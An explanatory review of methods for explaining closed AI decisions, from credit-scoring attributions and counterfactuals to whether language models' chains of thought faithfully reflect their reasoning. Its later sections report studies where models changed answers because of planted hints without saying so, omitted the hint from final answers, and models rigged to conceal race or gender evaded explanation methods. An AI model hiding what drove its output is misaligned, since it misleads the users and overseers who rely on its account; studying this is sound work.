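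Suppose the missed payment is someone else's and was recorded on the applicant's file by mistake. LIME and the Shapley values both make it look as if the missed payment lowered the score, which could encourage the applicant to contest it. But correcting the error would leave the score at 300. The anchor makes this clear, since insufficient income is enough for a refusal, but it doesn't show that the error will lower the score by 100 points once the applicant's income rises. The counterfactuals are the most useful of the four for recourse.

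Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* that organisations should keep a lasting record of everything anyone has observed the closed system do, instead of producing such answers one at a time. The record comes with a readable set of rules that must agree with every observation. When a new output contradicts the rules, an algorithm revises them. Developers, auditors and customers can then get different explanations from the same record. The table of eight applicants is a tiny version of this. The proposal assumes that the system stays fixed, which is a serious restriction for commercial products that companies keep updating.

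### Language and image models behind a paid interface

Text and images don't come with ready-made features the way credit data does, so an explanation method has to define them. For text, LIME usually treats each word as a feature and deletes some of them, although deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Anchors replaces words with similar ones so that the text stays coherent. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole image.

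Another problem is that these methods need many queries. By default, SHAP makes 500 extra calls to explain one output and LIME makes 5,000 (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, *Rule of Thumb*, 2026). If each call cost a tenth of a cent, one explanation would cost 50 cents with SHAP and $5 with LIME. That is affordable for a single disputed decision but not for every message a chatbot sends.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed output may not be due to the changed input. Some interfaces let the caller turn this randomness off. Otherwise, the caller has to repeat each query, sometimes many times, and compare averages. If a model approves an application 60% of the time, 100 repeats of each version are too few to detect a ten-point change reliably.

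Finally, many interfaces return an answer without its probability. In the credit example, if the lender reveals only "approved" or "refused", changing any one feature of the application still produces a refusal, so a method that changes one feature at a time assigns no importance to any feature. LIME also changes features in combination, so it still produces an explanation, but with different weights. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the weights are 0.56 for income and 0.22 each for address and payments, which are now tied.

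### Rule of Thumb uses past outputs

Rawal and colleagues avoid new queries altogether. Rule of Thumb needs only a collection of inputs and the outputs that the system has already given for them, and plain yes-or-no decisions will do. It fits one additive model to the whole collection:

C(x) ≈ F(Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

C(x) is the system's output, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the contribution of feature j, G is the best guess with no information, and F turns the total into a probability when the output is a yes-or-no decision. During training, the method repeatedly hides random features so that the remaining contributions have to give a reasonable estimate alone. A feature's importance is how much knowing its value should change a prediction of what the system will do.

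After the initial fit, explanations take almost no time. For a language model that predicted the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds on a laptop and each later one less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation.

The researchers also measured how well each method identified the passages human annotators had marked as important, on a scale where 0.5 is about chance and 1 is perfect. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. On film reviews that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano had classified, Rule of Thumb scored 0.72. These figures measure plausibility more than faithfulness, because the model may not have relied on the passages people found important.

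Rule of Thumb's results are stronger on models that the researchers rigged to hide their use of race or gender. These models behave differently when they receive the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, but this doesn't affect Rule of Thumb because it uses only real cases. In ten tests, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in at least 89% of explanations, while LIME and SHAP did so in 5% or less in all but one test.

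However, Rule of Thumb measures how well an input predicts the model's output, rather than how much it affects that output. If most people with sufficient income also have stable addresses, a stable address predicts approval better than its 50 points justify. Even a postcode that the lender never uses could look important. In one test, Rawal and colleagues altered medical data so that age no longer correlated with diabetes, and trained a model on it. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while LIME and SHAP gave it some. They count this as a success, and it is one for learning about diabetes, but someone asking about the model would want to know whether changing a patient's age changed its output.

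The method suits auditors better than individuals, since a person with one refusal has no collection of past decisions to analyse. Rawal and colleagues applied it to Amazon product listings gathered by the news organisation The Markup. The usual approach is to train a stand-in model on such data and explain the stand-in, but two stand-ins that were both 69% accurate gave different rankings of what mattered. Rule of Thumb found that Amazon's own brands had an advantage, as The Markup's stand-in had, but also that being sold by Amazon mattered. Its ranking also depends on modelling choices, because its additive model only approximates Amazon's system.

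### UNBOX and Hide and Seek use words for images

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for words that describe what an image classifier associates with a whole category. It starts with a prompt such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the closed classifier returns the probability of the category under study. One language model then suggests how to improve the prompt, and another rewrites it. UNBOX also tests individual words from successful prompts and reports the five that score highest.

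Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on two well-known classifiers by measuring how similar its words were to the correct category names. UNBOX scored 0.64 on the first and 0.49 on the second, while random words scored 0.03. Among rival methods that had access to the models' internals, the best scores were 0.77 and 0.40, each from a different method. For a category meant to recognise snorkels, UNBOX's words pointed to water, waves and marine animals. Similarity to the category name is an awkward measure, because a faithful description of a classifier that mistakes water for snorkels should score badly.

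UNBOX needs the category's probability, even when that value is very small. It is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so the maximum of 1,000 steps takes over four hours for one category. It works poorly on features that are hard to put into words, such as the textures of the foliage around howler monkeys in the training photographs.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier relies on a concept that the user names, such as smiling when it identifies men. Software that links text and images picks the 50 photographs that best match "smiling" and finds the matching regions. The method then hides those regions by blurring, blanking or one of five other techniques, whichever best removes the concept. The score for each photograph is the probability of "male" with the smile visible minus the probability with it hidden. The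 overall score is the average of these scores, scaled down when they vary widely between photographs. Testing each concept takes only about 100 queries.

On photographs of celebrities, Hide and Seek's ranking of concepts had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.62 with a benchmark, depending on the classifier, while rival methods reached at most 0.32. On everyday scenes, its correlation was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with at most 0.21 for the rival methods. The comparison somewhat favours Hide and Seek because the researchers built the benchmark by hiding concepts, as the method does.

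They also applied it to ten captioning models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and measured whether hiding an object made the captions use fewer male or female words. Ties were among the 20 most male-leaning of 79 objects in nine of the ten models, and toasters in eight. Cakes were among the 20 most female-leaning in seven. By chance, an object would land in a given one of these groups in two or three models. The method can't test lighting or happiness, because no single region of a picture contains them.

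### Whether explanations survive a typo

An explanation is hard to rely on if a trivial edit changes it. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the software company Workday tested a method that removes one word at a time and measures how far the model's confidence drops. This takes 101 queries for a text of 100 words. They edited film reviews and news stories by introducing typos, deleting or shuffling words, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. They then recorded how often the most important word changed across 64,800 comparisons.

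| Model | Top word changed | Top word changed although the prediction stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 8B | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 70B | 8.3% | 7.5% |

BERT and RoBERTa are older, much smaller models that many companies still use to classify text. The newer language models gave far steadier explanations. Deleting words changed the word ranked most important in 83% of cases for the older models and 20% for the newer ones, while synonyms and translation changed it in only 2% to 3% of cases for both groups. Some of the changes after deletion are appropriate, because an explanation should change when an edit removes the word that mattered most. The newer models differ from the older ones in both size and design, so the test can't show which made their explanations steadier.

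LIME was less stable than removing one word at a time. In a smaller comparison on BERT, its top word changed in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for the simpler method. Zhang and colleagues had access to label probabilities and switched off randomness where they could, so explanations would probably be less stable on systems that don't allow this. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a method that highlighted the longest word in every text would pass most of these tests.

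## What explanations made from outside cannot prove

A refused applicant might use an explanation to decide what to change, to check whether the lender relied on something improper, or to argue that the refusal was wrong. Several mathematical results since 2019 show that explanations computed from outside the system often can't support these uses. Each result depends on its own assumptions, and some of those assumptions don't hold for a system as simple as the three-feature credit score.

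### What a feature's share leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients.

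Suppose a lender scores people on income alone. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 400, and the reference applicant, who earns £60,000, scores 500. Completeness fixes income's share at 400 − 500 = −100. The applicant would probably conclude that a small raise would help. But the share would also be −100 if the score dipped just above £30,000 before climbing to 500, and then a small raise would hurt. Even a share of zero would not show that income has no effect, because the score could rise and fall between two incomes that have the same score.

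The theorem covers any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing from the attribution which one is true. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models of the first kind, and sensitivity its lowest chance across all models of the second kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule can guarantee a better result than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both sensitivity and specificity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by giving a model the behaviour they choose near the applicant, then changing its behaviour farther away until the attribution takes whatever value they want.

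The proof requires a feature that can take many values around the applicant's own, a reference group that includes values farther away, and a type of model flexible enough to behave differently in the two ranges. Neural networks usually meet the last condition. The credit score doesn't meet the first, because its features are all yes or no. The theorem doesn't cover LIME either. It shows that an attribution can't establish the effect of changing a feature when nothing else is known about the model, but it doesn't show that any particular SHAP explanation is misleading.

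Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to tell from attributions whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. LIME and simpler gradient methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance. One team studying clinical trials had made the kind of inference the theorem rules out, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

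*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that feature-by-feature scores fail for much simpler functions. It argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make these scores fail, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues favour deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, an applicant who wonders how a raise would affect their score could enter the higher income and look at the result, if the lender allowed it.

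### When explanations disagree

LIME and Shapley values gave the refused applicant's payment record different weights, but practitioners often run into worse conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They wanted the methods to agree on which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction, but didn't mind differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of them considered incomparable. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against it.

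Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features than on the COMPAS data, which had seven. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images divided into patches, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings. When the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of choosing.

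*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, because explanation methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the differences to two choices: how a method fills in the features it hides, and how it divides joint effects among features. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

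This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one of the methods must be broken, but it doesn't much help an applicant who has seen only one ranking and doesn't know that an equally defensible method would have put a different feature first.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used the same explanation method to compare models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of different types, such as decision trees and linear formulas, disagreed much more than models of the same type. Both explanations in a pair may be faithful, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways. So even if an auditor trains a stand-in that reproduces every decision of a closed system, the stand-in may reach those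 decisions differently.

### Explanations from the company that made the decision

An honest lender could cause all of these problems. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a dishonest one, comparing it to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes. Someone turned away can check that her shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

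Companies can build models that give innocent-looking explanations for decisions made on other grounds. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that someone who sees only one decision and its explanation can't tell such an explanation from an honest one. A lender's explanation, by itself, is therefore no evidence that the lender didn't discriminate, although the result doesn't show that companies lie.

People can learn more by comparing cases. If two applicants match on everything the lender may legitimately consider but get different decisions, something else must have made the difference. But such pairs can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on records of German loan applicants and swapped in other people's values for four sensitive features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner). Changing all four altered the decision 4.25% of the time on average,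 while changing only sex and marital status altered it 0.27% of the time. They estimate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of catching the discrimination.

A company can also limit how many queries it accepts. Even a complete test of the credit score would work only if the lender treated test queries like real applications. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that researchers look for cryptographic proofs of honest explanation, or for ways for users to pool what they observe.

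### Why a strange explanation rarely overturns a refusal

Recourse assumes that a loan refusal was correct, while contesting the refusal requires evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. They set aside objections to the standards themselves, including those about discrimination.

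On their account, a refusal can be wrong in two ways. It is wrong if the applicant would have repaid the loan, which nobody can usually know in advance. It is also wrong if the applicant's true data don't justify it, as when the lender breaks its own rule by refusing someone whose chance of repaying is above its cut-off for approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues show that when an explanation conflicts with common sense, even if common sense is right, the conflict proves only that the model is wrong about some case close to the applicant's. This limits what the applicant can conclude from such conflicts, which are the reason explanations seem useful here.

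Their example of a counterfactual comes from a decision tree trained on the German credit data. The tree refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Two nearly identical applications should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. The counterfactual doesn't show whether the lender should have approved the smaller loan or should refuse both. The example is somewhat extreme because the researchers let the tree grow without limits, and it was right 68% of the time on data where approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

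LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight for the same applicant, as if asking for more money improved the chances. If larger loans are in fact riskier, the model's estimated probabilities must be wrong for some similar applications. This is even weaker evidence of a wrong decision, because a wrong probability can still lead to the right one. With a 50% cut-off, a model that estimates an 80% chance of repayment will approve the applicant, and approval is still correct if the true chance is 60%.

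In the credit score example, "insufficient income" is an anchor for the applicant who scored 300. Suppose a stable address and a clean payment record ought to be enough for approval. Then the lender is wrong to refuse people who have both but lack sufficient income. This conflict doesn't help the applicant who scored 300, because she has neither. An applicant who had both would have a case with or without the anchor. The paper's counterexample also concerns someone who falls outside the common-sense rule, so the argument about anchors is less damaging than it first appears.

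### What would be enough

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

The first kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. A lender could have trained many models that perform about as well as the one it uses, for example by changing a random starting point. If 60 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. Unless the lender has a reason to prefer its own model, the refusal looks arbitrary. But that minimum is the size of the smaller group, which can never exceed half, so disagreement alone can't establish that the refusal was more likely wrong than right. It also doesn't establish how much disagreement should be enough.

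Applicants have a clearer case against a refusal when the lender's data on them are wrong. If the same model would approve an applicant once the mistake is corrected, the refusal is no longer justified. This proof assumes that the model is otherwise right, which a lender that relies on it can hardly deny. For this, applicants would need to see the data held on them and be able to run the model again with the corrected values.

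The third kind is evidence that the model did not use. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts, and a borrower could produce a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes, but this holds in general only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and has 100 applicants who each have a 92% chance. It approves them all and makes about eight mistakes. If new evidence shows that half have a 99% chance and half an 85% chance, it will refuse the second half, most of whom would have repaid. The lender then makes more mistakes than before, though this may suit it if it fears defaults more than lost customers.

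The model also cannot take the new fact as input, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and a person has to judge how much.

### A lower bar: grounds for a review

Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, where they count a decision as contestable if the applicant has enough information to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review. They don't discuss the paper by Freiesleben and colleagues, but the two papers overlap considerably.

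Huang and Grote are pessimistic about using standard counterfactuals to find data errors. They imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would discover the mistake if the bank told her it would have approved her with a ratio below some figure, and she knew hers was already lower. But the bank could instead give her a counterfactual about something else. Showing her the file would be simpler and more reliable.

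Huang and Grote are more optimistic about features that should play no part in a decision. If changing only an applicant's race would have turned a rejection into an interview, they think the applicant can demand a review, even if some smaller change would also have worked. This is more an exception to the conclusion of Freiesleben and colleagues than a refutation, since they had set discrimination aside. The exception is important because in these cases the counterfactual is itself the evidence of wrongdoing, and nobody needs to establish what the correct decision would have been.

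Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. It would have helped him to learn that a better score would have led to an interview, but he would still have had to show that his score reflected his condition and that the condition didn't affect his work.

A bigger obstacle is that many counterfactuals are true at once, and the company can choose to disclose a harmless one. Checking one feature at a time can also miss discrimination, because a model might accept a rejected applicant only if both their race and sex were different. Ten yes-or-no features of this kind would give 1,023 combinations to test.

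Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants choose a limited number of queries themselves, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also want such limited access. Both groups acknowledge that it would cost money and could expose business secrets. Huang and Grote add that too many queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a lender can't support challenges to its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. Neither proposal addresses the dishonest bouncer, because the lender would be answering the queries.

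### Two refused loans

Consider two people whom the credit score refuses. Both have a missed payment on file that belongs to someone else.

In the first case, the applicant scored 300 and would still score 300 if the record were corrected. By the standard of Freiesleben and colleagues, the mistake in the record does not justify reversing the refusal. It might justify a review under the lower standard, but the review would end in another refusal.

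The second applicant has sufficient income but no stable address, and scores 400. With the payment record corrected, the score is 500 and the lender should approve the loan. Whether the applicant finds this out depends on the explanation:

| What the lender provides | What the second applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | A stable address would have won approval |
| Anchor | No stable address and a missed payment were enough for refusal |
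| Shapley values, compared with someone who scores 550 | The missed payment cost 100 points and the address 50 |
| The file, and a chance to rerun the score | The missed payment is a mistake, and correcting it wins approval |

The counterfactual is true and could be good advice for recourse, but it might lead the applicant to move house because of someone else's missed payment. Wachter and colleagues' formula would always select this counterfactual because it penalises scores above 450. The anchor and the Shapley values do include the payment, so the applicant might think to dispute it.

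On Freiesleben and colleagues' account, only the last row gives the applicant grounds for reversal. The rerun is also a counterfactual, but it carries more weight than the one about the address because the applicant can prove, perhaps with a bank statement, that the changed value is correct.

### Models that are interpretable from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her argument that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful, and no guarantee of accountability. The credit score illustrates the alternative, because anyone with the formula can see what LIME's weights did not show about the payment record.

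One reply is that simple models are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often do better, but the evidence from the German credit data is mixed. A decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues let grow without limits was right 68% of the time, while one with at most three levels of questions was right 73% of the time. The neural networks that Le Merrer and Trédan trained on a version of the same data averaged 77%. The tests differed and involved only a few hundred people, so these figures can't show which kind of model is more accurate. A lender could train both kinds on its own data and measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the simple one.

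Another objection is the work of choosing meaningful variables, checking how the model combines them, and keeping it up to date. In Leonelli's proposed design, experts would specify every variable and connection in advance, and the institution would have to authorise each later change.

Companies also have secrets to protect. A short formula is easy to copy once it is public, and Huang and Grote warn that people who understand a model can game it, which tends to favour those already privileged. A lender could use an interpretable model and keep it secret, but then applicants would gain little. Le Merrer and Trédan demonstrated their misleading explanations on decision trees, which people generally consider easy to read. Interpretability therefore protects outsiders only if they, or an auditor they trust, can inspect the model the lender actually uses.

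The last objection is that some systems have no interpretable substitute. "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," Leonelli writes of large language models. The proposed design instead divides the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a map of variables connected by explicit probabilities. For a benefits claim, a language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, the network would reason from those facts, and a language model would put the result into words. A claimant could challenge a particular connection in the network.

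This is a design, not a working system, and Leonelli treats the translation from text to network as an unsolved problem. If the language model misread a payslip, the network's calculation would be transparent but based on the wrong income. The lack of a substitute is a serious objection for chatbots and for decisions that depend on long documents, but it doesn't excuse a lender whose data already fit in a table.

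## Whether language models explain themselves accurately

A language model has no short formula that a refused applicant could read, but unlike a credit score, it will reply when someone asks why. It writes that reply, like all its text, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in this process guarantees that the reply accurately describes how the model reached its output.

Many current models also write text, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes models that use internal "reasoning tokens", or pieces of text, to plan and compare alternatives. Because this text comes before the answer, it could help produce the answer rather than just explain it afterwards.

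*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) spells out what that would take, writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. C has to contain enough information to reach A, and it has to help cause A. P must also not influence A by any route that bypasses C. In symbols,

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

which means that someone who has read C would learn almost nothing more about A from reading P. Suppose a chatbot vets loan applications and its chain of thought discusses only income. If changing the applicant's nationality changes the decision but not the chain of thought, nationality has taken a shortcut past the written reasoning. A chain of thought could also list every relevant fact and still be for show, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts that Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting chains of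 thought short or inserting mistakes. How much the answer depended on the text varied widely from task to task.

### Hints that change the answer

Most tests look for one shortcut at a time. The usual design has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
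4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

In the cases that remain, the hint very probably caused the switch, so an explanation that leaves it out is unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some tests they attributed a suggested answer to an authority, and in others they gave the model sample questions in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations didn't mention the cause. Yanda Chen and colleagues then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended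 to be longer, so length is not a sign that an explanation is accurate. When further training taught models to exploit the hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought credited the hint.

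| What the hint claimed | Changed answers in which the reasoning credited it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags beside the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

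The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. The low rates for the first two hints are the more worrying ones for ordinary users, who often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or remind it of something it wrote earlier, but rarely paste in a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher counts, so a figure from one test isn't a fixed property of the model. Young also tried a method that searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The keyword search counted any reference to the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to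 more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment.

Young also compared the models' chains of thought with their final answers, which bears directly on closed products. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt told the models only to select an answer, so they may have left out the hint just because their replies were short. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually wouldn't see the hint acknowledged.

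Hint tests may also be becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests work only on models that follow the hint, which fewer and fewer do. When a model ignores the hint, researchers have nothing to measure, but its explanations could still be unfaithful about everything else.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case, as a faithful explanation should. The test doesn't require tricking the model.

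They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions drawn from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and explained it. The researchers then picked a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Other language models predicted the answer to the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

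gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from every model improved predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 36.5%. The result held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations carry information about a model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, also reached a positive result, though Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that it came from a single domain.

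Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help, regardless of its source. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, using only models that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
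| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations were more useful than those written by a different model that had seen only the case and the answer. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack. The advantage is small, though, since the other model's explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

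Some explanations also failed badly in ways the averages don't show. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with most of the leading models at 6% to 8%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A user who saw only the first answer would have no reason to think gender mattered.

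The evidence doesn't suggest that models generally use explanations to hide prejudice. In an income-prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, which are harder to weigh in a sentence or two, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the remaining error comes from models answering inconsistently, which no explanation can predict, but repeated runs of two models showed that this accounted for less than half of it.

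### Asking what would change the answer

Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change their own result more than how to predict other people's. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested whether models can give such counterfactual explanations of their own decisions.

The researchers built datasets small enough that they could give a model every possible case, as with the eight applicants for the credit score. One dataset had 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the models had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. Because the researchers had every answer, they could find the smallest change that flipped a decision and compare it with the change the model gave. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

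When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the models' suggestions almost always worked but changed far more than necessary. On the heart disease data, o3's suggestions overshot the necessary change by an average of half the full range of the data. When asked how a cheap house could have been valued above $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer is true but nearly useless, because it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

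When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested changes that were too small to work. On the income data, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. An applicant who followed this advice could raise their income by the suggested amount and still be refused. Random variation in the answers isn't the main cause, because 91% of one model's failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

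Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with film reviews and pairs of sentences in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it, then had each model classify its edited text. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models also more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as important. The two studies are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, not how close it came to the smallest edit that would have worked. The classification of a film review is also easier to change, since replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" is often enough.

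Their most useful finding for designers is that telling models to identify the key reasons first and then edit those parts made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. The explanations looked more human and changed less of the text, but they flipped the answer less often. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, saw a related effect when GPT-4o-mini judged whether students were extroverts from their forum posts. When told to focus on style and emotion, the model cited them more often, though it still mentioned topics. This was a small test of a single personality trait, and one person sorted the explanations. But an explanation that follows instructions about what to mention can reflect the instructions as much as the decision, and the company that runs a chatbot writes many of those instructions where users can't see them.

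Anyone with query access can check a counterfactual explanation by making the suggested change to the input and querying the model again. Both teams did this in a new conversation, because the first answer may influence the second if both are in the same conversation.

### What companies show of the reasoning

Users mostly can't read the chain of thought. The table shows what three companies give the developers who build products on their models, and those developers decide how much users see. The table draws on *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed such features in May 2026, and on the companies' documentation.

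| Company | What developers can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasoning summary or nothing, depending on a setting |
| OpenAI | A reasoning summary and a count of the hidden tokens |
| Google | The model's thinking, displayed beside the response in a console for developers |

*Beyond Training* also lists an option to see the full text of Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic tells developers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought". Anthropic did show the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its Fable and Mythos models now return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1* warns that users may then see no output from an agent for minutes, and it suggests turning on short progress notes about what the model has found and will do next. These notes help people follow the work but explain little about why the model chose one option over another.

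Anthropic's *extended thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summarizing a model's reasoning. It doesn't specify the misuse, but one plausible concern is that a competitor could train its own model on the full text. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, and it charges customers for all the hidden text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can display the full reasoning of OpenAI's downloadable models, but notes that the models the company hosts won't offer this for now. Hiding the reasoning is therefore a choice made for particular products.

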